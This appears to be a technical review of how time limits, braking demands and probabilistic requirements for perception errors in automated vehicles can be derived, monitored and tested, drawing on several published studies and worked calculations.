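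In tests on recorded drives, 65% to 93% of the perception errors examined fell below the measure's thresholds for a critical error. In one case, a detector called BEVFusion missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, yet the demand stayed at or below 2.4 metres per second squared because both vehicles slowed down and stopped. However, BEVFusion wasn't driving the car in that recording. A car that relied on it might not have slowed down and could then have crashed.

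### Fourteen missed frames

In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO derive a limit for a specific system and connect it to the detector's error rate. They studied an automated vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle detects other cars with PointPillars, the lidar network that Buerkle and colleagues also tested.

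| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) |
| Comfortable braking | 2.01 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 2.86 m/s² |
| Maximum acceleration | 3.02 m/s² |
| Frame rate | 10 per second |
| Consecutive misses before the tracker drops an object | 9 |

At full speed, the vehicle begins to brake comfortably 34.7 metres from the stopped car, to stop 4 metres short of it. If PointPillars misses the car in a few frames, the tracker keeps it on the object list and the vehicle continues to brake. After nine misses in a row, the tracker drops the car. The planner then has no obstacle to brake for, and the vehicle may speed up.

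When PointPillars detects the stopped car again, the vehicle can compensate for the interruption by braking harder than before. Braking harder can no longer prevent a crash once the remaining distance is less than v² / (2 × 2.86), where v is the vehicle's speed. Using a physical model and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the shortest interruption in detection that makes a crash possible lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car.

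The braking rates show why the limit is so short. With 19.65 metres left, the vehicle has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. If it then accelerates as hard as it can for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 metres per second and needs 15.4 of the remaining 15.5 metres to stop. At ten frames per second, braking can therefore be safely interrupted for four frames but not five. Adding the nine missed frames that the tracker can cover to these five gives 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds.

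The result depends heavily on assuming that the vehicle accelerates at full power towards a car it has just lost track of. If it only held its speed, the interruption could last almost 1.1 seconds, and it would take 11 frames instead of five. Stronger braking would also lengthen the shortest hazardous interruption, to about 0.84 seconds with full acceleration and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

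The 0.48 seconds, however, include no delay after PointPillars finds the car again. If the vehicle kept accelerating for another 0.8 seconds while the software confirmed the object and the brakes responded, even a very short interruption would be hazardous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found this kind of delay in simulation. When the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object.

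Salay and colleagues define the hazardous pattern as at least 14 misses during the approach, in any order. This definition includes some harmless sequences. For example, two separate groups of nine misses total 18, but neither group interrupts braking for long enough to be dangerous. The researchers accept this because the definition is meant to cover every dangerous sequence.

### The linking expression

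Developers usually test a detector on separate frames, which gives an error rate per frame. To get from there to the probability of 14 misses in one approach, Salay and colleagues use what they call a *linking expression*. Let p be the probability that PointPillars misses the car ahead in a single frame. Braking comfortably from full speed takes 5.5 seconds, so an approach has at most 55 frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of at least 14 is

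P = Σ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55.

Here C(55, l) is the number of ways to spread l misses over 55 frames, and the rest of the term is the probability of each arrangement.

The researchers measured p on frames from the KITTI recordings that had a car ahead. They separately treated crowded scenes, which had more than ten objects within 40 metres. To allow for chance variation in the samples, they added to each measured rate a margin based on a 99% confidence interval.

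| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with margin | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Weighting the scenes by how common they are gives about one hazardous approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres, so a hazardous approach would occur about once in 5,000 kilometres. They also assume that every such approach ends in a crash, which makes the estimate more pessimistic.

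PointPillars missed fewer cars in crowded scenes, but these scenes account for almost 90% of the calculated risk because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames and had to add a large margin to the measured rate. Without that margin, the measured rate of 4.5% would give a probability of about one in ten million, roughly 20,000 times lower than the figure in the table. Testing more crowded frames could therefore greatly reduce the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

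The assumption that misses are independent matters even more. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose PointPillars missed the stopped car in every frame in 6.7% of approaches and never missed it in the rest. The miss rate per frame would still be 6.7%, but the probability of at least 14 misses would also be 6.7%, almost 6,000 times the probability if misses were independent. In the worst case, where every approach with any misses has exactly 14, the probability would be 55 × 0.067 / 14 = 26%.

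Salay and colleagues suggest using different linking expressions for different conditions. Rain might cause misses that are nearly independent from frame to frame, whereas a car's reflective paint would affect the whole approach. To choose between expressions, developers would need test sequences that show how long misses last. Salvi and colleagues later reused the stopped-car scenario, with its nine misses plus five, for their camera detector.

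### Counting the chances to brake

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) avoid the independence assumption when arguing that a vehicle is safe. Their example is a car that drives at constant speed v along a straight, single-lane road with occasional stationary obstacles. Its perception system estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle f times per second. As soon as one estimate falls below threshold c, the car brakes fully until it stops.

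The car needs a distance b to stop, and c is larger than b. The difference, c − b, is a buffer in which the car can still begin to brake in time. While crossing it, the car receives at least

k = ⌊(c − b) · f / v⌋

distance estimates, where the brackets mean rounding down. A collision happens only if all of them are too high. In the earlier braking example, the car covers 26.7 metres during the 1.33 seconds available for detection. With a buffer of that length, k is again 13.

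If each estimate has a probability p of being too high, the probability of a collision depends on how the errors are related. In the worst case, the errors occur together, so either all 13 estimates are too high or none are, and the probability of a collision is p. If the estimates have different error probabilities, the probability of a collision is at most the lowest of these, because a collision requires all 13 estimates to be too high.

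To argue the opposite, that a vehicle is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors are independent. They expect errors in neighbouring frames to occur together more often than they would by chance, so independence is the most favourable case they consider realistic. The probability of a collision is then at least pᵏ⁺¹. The exponent is k + 1 rather than k because the car may receive an extra estimate at the start of the buffer. If this lower bound is above the target, the car fails to meet it.

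The two limits can be far apart. For p = 0.001 and k = 13, the upper limit is one collision per 1,000 obstacles, while the lower limit is 10⁻⁴². The additional frames account for the entire difference, and they lower the collision rate only to the extent that their errors are independent.

The upper limit is still useful if obstacles are rare. In the paper's example, the car meets fewer than 0.01 stationary objects per kilometre and fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them. This gives fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, or one per 100,000 kilometres. Developers can measure the two rates separately, and they can measure the braking failure rate without driving on public roads.

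The amount of data needed is also manageable. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues set limits of 0.001 objects per kilometre and a failure rate of 0.001. If the true values are half these limits, about 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 kilometres of road data give a good chance of showing that both limits are met, with a combined confidence of 90%.

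This result assumes that a single low distance estimate makes the car brake. If the software waited for three in a row, any of the three could fail, and the upper limit for p = 0.001 would rise to 0.003. The model also treats needless braking as harmless, so a car that brakes constantly would count as perfectly safe. Vaicenavicius and colleagues say that a realistic analysis would have to include the risk of a rear-end collision.

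### Multiplying errors by dangerous situations

Many errors occur when nothing dangerous is nearby. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use this to estimate a vehicle's mean time between failures (MTBF), with a failure defined as a collision. The researchers, from Intel and Mobileye, multiply the rate of perception errors λ_p by the probability p_S that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error causes a collision:

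λ = λ_p · p_S, and MTBF = 1 / λ.

They applied the model to missed vehicles on German motorways. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the two vehicles could collide within 5 seconds. In drone recordings of motorway traffic, this was the case about 20% of the time. (The paper also prints 17.6%, which is the figure for speeds of 100 to 130 km/h alone.)

Human drivers on these motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To reach an MTBF of 100,000 hours, an automated vehicle could have at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses per hour, or one in 20,000 hours. PointPillars far exceeded this rate, with three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total in 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset. Oboril and colleagues counted each frame as a separate miss, which gives 12.1 per hour and an MTBF of about 25 minutes. They chose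 PointPillars to illustrate the model and expect a vehicle with several sensors to do much better.

The multiplication is valid only if errors and dangerous situations are independent. Dense traffic could violate this assumption, because vehicles drive closer together and also hide one another from the sensors. The two rates also come from different places, since the Lyft recordings weren't made on German motorways. Oboril and colleagues used the Lyft recordings because they had no public motorway dataset large enough for testing perception.

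Counting frames instead of events greatly lowers the MTBF, which would be about 2.3 hours with three misses instead of 17. Neither figure reflects whether a miss lasted long enough to cause a crash. The three misses lasted 1.1 seconds on average, which is less than the 1.33 seconds in the braking example but more than the 0.48 seconds of interrupted braking in the stopped-car study. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the same error rate for one miss of 500 frames as for 100 misses of five frames each, although the consequences would be very different.

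Oboril and colleagues did consider how long false detections last. If two vehicles drive at 130 km/h and the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared because of a false detection, the braking must last some time before it can cause a severe rear-end collision. A false detection of one second can cause one only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. Such short gaps were rare enough in the motorway data that they left false detections out of their calculation.

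The model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes late detection directly. A vehicle can overlook a hazard for a short period, after which an accident occurs with some probability. The model also assumes that late detection doubles the rate at which the driving software fails in a hazardous situation, for example from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Developers would have to replace this assumption with a value for their own vehicle, which requires knowing how late the detection was and how much braking distance remained.

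## Why a single time limit is hard to write into a safety requirement

The limit of 1.33 seconds applies to one car approaching a stationary obstacle at one speed. A safety requirement has to cover every drive, and no single time limit does that well.

### The limit changes with the scene

If an obstacle comes into view at distance D, the time left to detect that the network has missed it is

T = (D − m − v² / (2a)) / v − L.

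Here v is the car's speed, a is its braking deceleration, m is the distance it should keep from the obstacle, and L is the delay between the alarm and full braking. As in the earlier example, the table uses a sight distance of 80 metres, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a 4-metre margin and a delay of 0.8 seconds.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time left for detection | Whole frames at 10 per second |
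|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 5.97 s | 59 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.8 m | 3.02 s | 30 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 1.33 s | 13 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 52.1 m | 0.16 s | 1 |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75.0 m | None | 0 |

At 30 metres per second, braking takes 75 of the 76 available metres, so the car can't stop in time even if the monitor raises the alarm immediately.

The time limit also depends on road grip, the distance at which the obstacle comes into view, and the obstacle's own speed. At 20 metres per second, a wet road that reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared cuts the limit from 1.33 to 0.5 seconds. If the road is dry but the obstacle only comes into view at 60 metres, the limit is 0.33 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second has no time to spare for a stationary lorry, but if the lorry is moving away at 10 metres per second, the closing speed is 20 metres per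 second and the limit is 1.33 seconds.

A single limit would have to suit the worst of these cases, so the system would raise an alarm at the first inconsistent frame and produce hundreds of false alarms an hour. A limit of 1.33 seconds for every drive would be too long at 25 metres per second and needlessly strict at 10.

Engineers calculate such times separately for each scenario, according to *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), which draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and 3 researchers. One of the researchers described deriving the reaction time from different scenarios, including the vehicle's speed and how long it takes to stop. A solution architect at Volvo said that engineers calculate accuracy for all scenarios and then "take the worst scenario". For time limits, this works only if developers also restrict the scenarios,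 for instance by capping the speed, because the worst scenario would otherwise leave no time to react.

Saeeda and Abraham also use the term "timing debt", which builds up when a company changes its computing hardware or software without updating its timing requirements. In the example, a new, slower network could raise the 0.8-second delay to 1 second. The limit at 20 metres per second would then fall from 13 frames to 11, and a persistence rule tuned to the old limit might be too slow. The paper doesn't give any company's actual time limit.

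### The start of an error is often unclear

Engineers disagree about time limits even for ordinary electronic faults. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that, under common industry practice, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) reports that this subjectivity often hinders agreement on the interval for trucks, whose electronics many companies develop and integrate.

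The start is also uncertain for an output insufficiency, because nothing breaks. Andrew Backhouse, a collision-avoidance specialist at the driving-software company Zenseact, told James (2023, *Using validator design and SoTIF processes to address the million miles problem*) that ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the fault tolerant time interval for such insufficiencies.

A 4.5-metre car rolling out from behind a hedge at 3 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds to come fully into view. If the clock starts when the front bumper appears, a limit of 1.33 seconds runs out before the whole car is visible. Starting the clock when the whole car is visible gives the detector an extra 1.5 seconds, in which a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres. Developers could start the clock when half the car is visible, but they would need reliable labels for how much of each object is hidden,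 and KITTI's occlusion labels are inconsistent.

It is also unclear whether the clock should restart when the detector briefly recovers. Suppose the limit is 13 frames and a detector repeatedly misses a cyclist for 12 frames, then detects her for one. If every detection resets the clock, this detector never exceeds the limit, although it misses her in 92% of frames. Salay and colleagues' stopped-car study avoids this problem by counting all misses during an approach, in any order, but this gives a number of misses rather than a duration.

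Another problem is that the monitor in the vehicle can't start its clock until it finds an inconsistency. If the camera's detector misses a stationary lorry from 80 metres onwards and the lidar first detects it at 60 metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has already used 1 of its 1.33 seconds when the monitor counts the first inconsistent frame. A persistence rule that waits for five frames would raise the alarm after 1.4 seconds, slightly too late, even though the rule itself takes less than half a second.

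### A percentage of frames doesn't limit duration

Hawkins's requirement is to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. It starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Developers use this number and the number of signs the vehicle is expected to encounter to calculate the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The system architect then specifies in how many frames the vehicle must detect each sign to respond safely. Hawkins gives no values for these steps, so readers can't check how they lead to 95%.

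At 20 metres per second and ten frames per second, a vehicle that holds its speed covers those 80 metres in 4 seconds, or 40 frames. If the requirement applies to each sign separately, it allows two missed frames. Even two in a row last only 0.2 seconds, which is harmless at most points of the approach. But if testers pool the frames from 20 signs, the requirement allows 40 misses, so a detector could pass without ever detecting one of the signs. At that rate, if a vehicle met 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the detector would miss 25 of them.

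The final wording omits the number of frames needed for each sign. Including it would have ruled out this detector. A requirement closer to the derivation could specify, for example, at least five detections of every sign before the last point where the vehicle can still brake comfortably.

In the next step of the example, Hawkins combines the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position into a single requirement that the detector's mean average precision shall be at least 0.90. He notes that developers must justify why this threshold satisfies all three original requirements. However, shuffling the frames into random order changes neither the mean average precision nor the percentage of correct frames. A measure that does not depend on the order of frames cannot limit how long an error lasts, however high the threshold.

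The requirement for false detections is also hard to interpret. The detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where no stop sign exists. Taken literally, this forbids only false detections that the network reports with more than 99% confidence. If it means that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign must be free of false detections, it allows 360 frames with false detections an hour at ten frames per second. A vehicle that waits for several detections would probably never stop for these if they were isolated, but if they were consecutive, the detector would report a nonexistent stop sign for 36 seconds.

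An earlier requirement came closer to setting a duration. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) considered a car approaching a crossing at 60 km/h with a camera that records 30 images per second. In a sequence of images, the detector should miss each object in no more than one frame out of five. The rule applies to each object, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty in every frame fails it.

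But the wording is ambiguous about which five frames count. If the rule applies to any five frames in a row, the longest permitted gap is one frame, or a thirtieth of a second. If it applies to the average over the whole sequence, a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds appears in 150 frames, and the detector may miss 30 of them. If those 30 come in a row, the car travels almost 17 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

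Gauerhof and colleagues based their limit of one missed frame in five on the software. They expected that limited computing power might prevent the network from identifying every object in every frame, and that the next component would ignore changes lasting a single frame. They used braking to set a separate requirement, that the car identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from the crossing. They assumed that comfortable braking reduces the speed by about 20 km/h each second, which would stop the car in about 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds before it has to brake, but the paper doesn't use this time to set the limit on missed frames.

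Practitioners get little guidance on which form to choose. Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people, including requirement engineers and a functional safety manager, for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). They found that monitors are hard to specify because suitable metrics and guidance from standards are lacking. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024, but Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld point out in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) that standards state what developers must achieve but rarely how. Some of the practitioners they interviewed knew ISO/PAS 8800, but company-wide procedures for conforming to it were largely absent.

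### Which part of the software should meet the limit

Even with a well-chosen time limit, developers have to decide what it applies to. They could require the detector to recover, the monitor to raise an alarm, or the vehicle to begin braking within that time. Only the braking limit directly concerns avoiding a collision, but separate teams and suppliers need limits for their own components.

Yano and Azumi describe five gaps between the usual methods for analysing timing and the software in automated vehicles:

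- Schedulers assign computing time to small pieces of software, whereas safety depends on the whole chain from sensor to brakes.
- A deadline for each piece isn't enough, because the age of the data and the time difference between sensors also matter.
- Most models cover only the main processor, although graphics processors, memory and communication also cause delays.
- Processing time varies strongly with the scene and with whatever else the computer is running.
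- A late result has no clear meaning for safety until developers connect it to the vehicle's fallback, such as an emergency stop.

The first of these gaps can occur even if every component meets its deadline. In the Autoware configuration they describe, one timer starts the tracking stage every 100 milliseconds and another starts the control stage every 30. A detection that arrives just after the tracking timer has fired waits almost 100 milliseconds for the next one, and the resulting command can wait almost 30 more. These waits can add up to 130 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2.6 metres.

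Processing time also tends to rise when delays are most dangerous. In *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 200 hours of driving by Pony.ai test vehicles. Perception took up 74% of the computer's response time. Its modules typically took longest in heavy traffic and near-accidents, and several times a vehicle had to brake hard because lidar perception was late. The researchers concluded that neither the average nor the maximum processing time reflects safety on its own, because the effect of a delay depends on speed, braking distance and traffic. Yano and Azumi still list scene-dependent processing times as an open problem in 2026.

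A monitor could check for late results as well as wrong ones. Yano and Azumi want the software to predict a missed deadline while the calculation is still running. Warning too late leaves no time for a safe reaction, but warning too early causes needless emergency manoeuvres. Persistence rules involve the same compromise, so a vehicle that uses both must fit two waiting times into one limit.

### Calculating a limit for each road user

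Since the limit depends on the scene, the vehicle could calculate it while driving. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, Harvard and NVIDIA, 2022) does this for processing time by estimating how slowly the vehicle can process camera images without hitting any of the road users around it.

For each road user, the software looks for the longest processing time l that still allows the car to brake. The car travels a distance d₁ while it perceives and confirms the road user, and d₂ while it brakes. With s as the distance from the car's present position to the road user's future position, the condition is

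d₁ + d₂ ≤ 0.9 · s.

The car must also end up slower than the road user, or stop if the road user is stationary. The reaction time is

t = l + 5 · (l − l₀),

where l₀ is the current processing time and 5 is the number of frames the software needs to confirm an object. The shortest processing time among the road users in a camera's view determines how many frames per second that camera needs.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead needs 40.8 metres to stop at Zhuyi's standard braking rate of 4.9 metres per second squared. That leaves 31.2 of the permitted 72 metres, or 1.56 seconds of reaction time. If the system currently processes 30 frames per second, l is about 0.29 seconds, so 3.5 frames per second would be enough.

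The reaction-time formula seems to allow too low a frame rate when time is short. It counts confirmation time only to the extent that l exceeds l₀, so if the two are equal, it adds no time for confirming an object over five frames. With 0.2 seconds of reaction time and the same l₀, the formula gives about 16 frames per second, whereas counting the full time for all five frames would give 30.

Hsiao and colleagues tested Zhuyi with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios. In one, the car ahead changes lanes at the last moment and reveals a stationary obstacle. At 40 mph, the software needed about 6 frames per second to avoid a collision, and Zhuyi's peak estimates of the required rate ranged from 6.5 to 11.7. Its estimates were also high enough to avoid collisions in the other scenarios. Three cameras together never needed more than 32 of the 90 frames per second available.

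A monitor could use the reaction time from this calculation as its limit for each road user. While the car is driving, however, Zhuyi takes road users' positions from the car's own perception system and their future paths from the car's predictions. If the detector misses a pedestrian, Zhuyi calculates no limit for that pedestrian. If the pedestrian is the only road user in a camera's view, the error also relaxes that camera's limit to the longest permitted processing time, 1 second, which reduces its required rate to one frame per second. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and not yet detected objects to future work.

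A second source could partly solve this problem. If the monitor calculated a limit for every obstacle in a lidar occupancy grid, it would also have a limit for a pedestrian the camera's detector missed. The monitor would still depend on the lidar, and it would have to make cautious assumptions about how an unidentified obstacle might move.

### Limiting the braking instead of the time

Developers could also replace the time limit with a limit on the braking that an error would force on the car. Kaul and colleagues treat a missed object as critical once avoiding it requires braking at 4 metres per second squared or more. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second reaches this threshold 1.2 seconds after a stationary obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second it takes almost 6.5 seconds, and at 30 the required braking exceeds the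 threshold from the start. A single braking limit therefore produces a different time limit for each speed.

For false detections, Kaul and colleagues multiply the duration of the error by the average braking it would cause, which gives a score in metres per second. In one recording, a false object lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds, and would have caused average braking of 1.46 metres per second squared, for a score of 17.5. Another would have caused braking of 6.4 metres per second squared but lasted only three frames, and scored 9.5. The second error would probably be worse for a driver following close behind, because sudden hard braking is more dangerous for them than a long, gentle slowdown. The score also can't be read as a real loss of speed, since the highest in the tests was 200 metres per second, far faster than cars drive.

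The measures can also greatly overstate the danger of an error. They use a generous test for possible collisions that ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify safety.

Neither measure works during a drive, because both need labels to establish that the perception system missed an object or reported a false one. They don't rely on the system they evaluate, but they can be used only in requirements that developers test on recordings. In the vehicle, a monitor could calculate the braking demand for an object that one sensor reports and another doesn't, but not for an object that both sensors missed.

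### Setting limits for speed ranges

A table of limits for different speed ranges needs much less information. The car can measure its own speed from the rotation of its wheels, so a detector that misses a pedestrian can't lengthen the limit. But each range has to use the limit for its highest speed. In the example, the monitor has about 3 seconds to raise the alarm when the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, but only 1.33 seconds if the range extends to 20 metres per second.

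The table also depends on an assumed sight distance and braking rate. If a parked lorry hides the obstacle until the car is 40 metres away, a car at 20 metres per second can't stop in time even with an immediate alarm. At 10 metres per second, it would still have almost 2 seconds to spare. The vehicle could take typical sight distances from a map, or use its lidar to measure how much open road lies ahead. That measurement would depend on the lidar sensor but not on the detector that the monitor checks.

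Developers can also choose the car's speed to suit the monitor. If a persistence rule nearly always raises its alarm within 0.5 seconds of the first miss, the car in the example can drive at up to 84 km/h with 80 metres of sight, but only about 52 km/h with 40 metres. Bansal and colleagues similarly derived a speed limit from their obstacle detector's range. This seems to be the easiest option to write into a requirement, because testers can check the monitor against one fixed time and the speed against a table. But the car would have to slow down near every parked lorry, including the many with nobody behind them.

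### Limiting how often long errors occur

A probabilistic requirement would permit errors of any length but require longer ones to be rarer. Backhouse argues in James's interview that needless braking for less than a tenth of a second is less hazardous than longer braking, so the requirement can allow it more often. A requirement that treated both as equally dangerous would be unnecessarily strict.

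To write such a requirement for missed objects, developers need to know which sequences of errors are dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2025) propose MoSAFE, a method that works backwards from a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle to the error sequences that can cause it. Developers enter these sequences in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, and can then calculate probabilities. The 14 misses in the stopped-car study are one such sequence. Each sequence belongs to a particular scenario, so developers still have to account for the scene, but they do so before the drive.

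Other probabilistic models omit duration. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a vehicle on German motorways needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to average a million hours between collisions. They point out that dangerous situations depend on speed, road type and traffic, so city driving would need a different threshold.

A requirement can also use probabilities to allow for variable processing times, for instance by limiting how often a calculation may take longer than 100 milliseconds. But Yano and Azumi warn against including the scene's effect on processing time in the same probability, since much of the workload is predictable once the number of objects is known. If the software is always late on crowded streets but nowhere else, and those streets make up 1% of driving, it still meets its deadline 99% of the time. They suggest calculating the expected time from the scene and using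 probabilities only for the remaining variation.

A probabilistic limit depends on probabilities that developers estimated from recordings. It needs no measurement of the scene during the drive, so failing to detect a pedestrian can't change it. Very long errors are too rare to count directly, so Backhouse proposes fitting a statistical curve to the longest ones observed and using it to estimate how often even longer ones occur. This works if the longest errors have the same causes as the shorter ones. For example, a smooth curve fitted to cases where a detector occasionally loses a car for a few frames wouldn't show that the same detector never recognises an overturned lorry.

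Zenseact's vehicles would supply some of the data through "validators", software that checks earlier outputs against newer information. If the system brakes for a pedestrian and the next frames show an empty road, the validator can cancel the braking and record how long the error lasted. But if the detector never finds the overturned lorry and no other sensor contradicts it, the validator records no error, and the statistics omit the longest one.

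## Testing the checks and finding the errors they miss

A monitor logs only the errors it detects. To find the errors it misses, developers have to test it where they know the correct answer. They can replay drives that people have labelled, cause errors on purpose, or use a simulator that gives the true position of every object.

### Replaying labelled drives

In a replay, developers run the detector and the monitor on a recording and compare the monitor's alarms with the detector's errors. This gives the monitor's recall and false alarm rate on real images, with errors that the detector actually makes.

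In a recorded drive, the car doesn't react to the system being tested. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the driver in the recording still brakes, and a false alarm from the monitor doesn't make the car brake and risk being hit from behind. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have had to brake, but they warn that such measures don't replace tests in which the car responds.

Replays also need many errors. Suppose a monitor catches every error in a test. To show with confidence 1 − α that it overlooks less than a share p of all errors, the test must contain at least

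N = −ln(α) / p

independent errors. For p = 1% and 95% confidence, N is 300. Successive frames of one missed pedestrian don't count separately because they are too alike. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, use the same formula for fatal accidents and assume that a new frame adds information only after the car has moved 1 to 10 metres. If a detector loses a pedestrian for a dangerously long time once in ten hours of driving, testers need about 3,000 hours of labelled recordings to collect 300 cases.

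### Injecting faults into sensor data

Testers can get errors faster by damaging recorded data. They know in which frame the fault begins, so they can also measure the detection delay. The software that Possenti and colleagues released in November 2026 has 94 routines for this, in five categories:

| Category | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Broken lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
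| Environment | Fog, dirt on the sensor | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Sensor turned in its mounting | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensor software | Frozen or delayed frames | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combined | Faulty lidar scanner in fog | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each fault lasts for a burst of consecutive frames, and most have four severity levels. A crack or a patch of dirt keeps the same pattern throughout the burst, while other faults change in every frame. A temporal check will probably do better on the changing faults because they make detections flicker, whereas a patch of dirt can hide the same part of the scene in every frame. The software records the fault and its severity for each frame, so testers can calculate the detection rate and delay for each kind of fault.

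Possenti and colleagues have not yet tested any monitor this way, and their published examples show single damaged frames. Their main finding, from a review of earlier research, is that having several sensors may not protect adequately against three of the five categories. Software faults corrupt or delay data before fusion, calibration faults shift a sensor's data while the sensor seems to work normally, and combined faults can look like ordinary clutter.

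The fault-injection routines handle each sensor's data separately, so to simulate a fog bank that affects the camera and the lidar together, a tester would have to plan matching bursts of faults for both. Fault injection also covers only faults that somebody thought of.

### Letting the simulated car react

In a closed-loop simulation, the car acts on what it perceives, so a missed pedestrian can cause a collision and a false alarm can cause a needless stop. Testers can run each scenario with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures for comparing the runs: the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. Suppose the monitor reduces collisions from 40 to 15 across 1,000 runs but needlessly stops the car in another 80 runs. Recall measured on a replay couldn't show that the monitor prevented 25 collisions, because an alarm that comes too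 late for the car to brake still counts as a caught error.

The survey also cites work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. But simulated images differ from real ones, so a detector may make different errors on them. Simulations also tend to cover few situations. *EvoEye* (2026), for example, evaluates its monitor with Baidu's Apollo software on two kinds of scenario, a car cutting in on a highway and an intersection without protected turns.

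Testers can avoid unrealistic images by putting errors directly into the list of detected objects. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using a framework first posted in October 2025. They use "hallucination" to mean any false picture of the surroundings that reaches the car's control software. In their simulation, a car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles that had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. They ran the simulation 18,356 times, with injection switched on in 9,661 of the runs.

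The table compares the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without) with the odds when injection was off.

| Injected error | Collision odds, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed detection of one vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| False detection of a vehicle | 2.23 |
| Data delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 |
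| Distances multiplied by a fixed random factor | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Permanent errors, which last for a whole run, raised the odds by a factor of 3.86, and intermittent ones by 2.34. Permanent errors are also the hardest for temporal checks to detect.

The figure for permanent errors probably understates their danger, because most runs in this condition contained no error. The software decided at the start of each run whether to inject one, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Averaged over the settings, about 18% of the runs contained an error. The published coefficients imply that about 1.3% of runs without injection ended in a collision. If the error-free runs in the permanent condition had the same collision rate, about one in five runs with a permanent error ended in a collision.

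The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. Nascimento and colleagues report that the average closest distance to another vehicle fell by 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres without injection to 6.89 metres in the permanent condition. If the 18% of runs with an error caused the whole drop, the average distance in those runs would have fallen by 9.5 metres, which is more than the original 8.62 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look sounder, because injection at probabilities of 1% and 5% didn't significantly change the odds of a collision.

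The ranking also depends on the layout of the intersection. Rotating the detected positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds didn't significantly change them. Nascimento and colleagues used simplified control software and did not test a monitor, so their results help developers decide which errors are most important for a monitor to catch but don't show whether any monitor catches them.

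### Errors that leave no inconsistency

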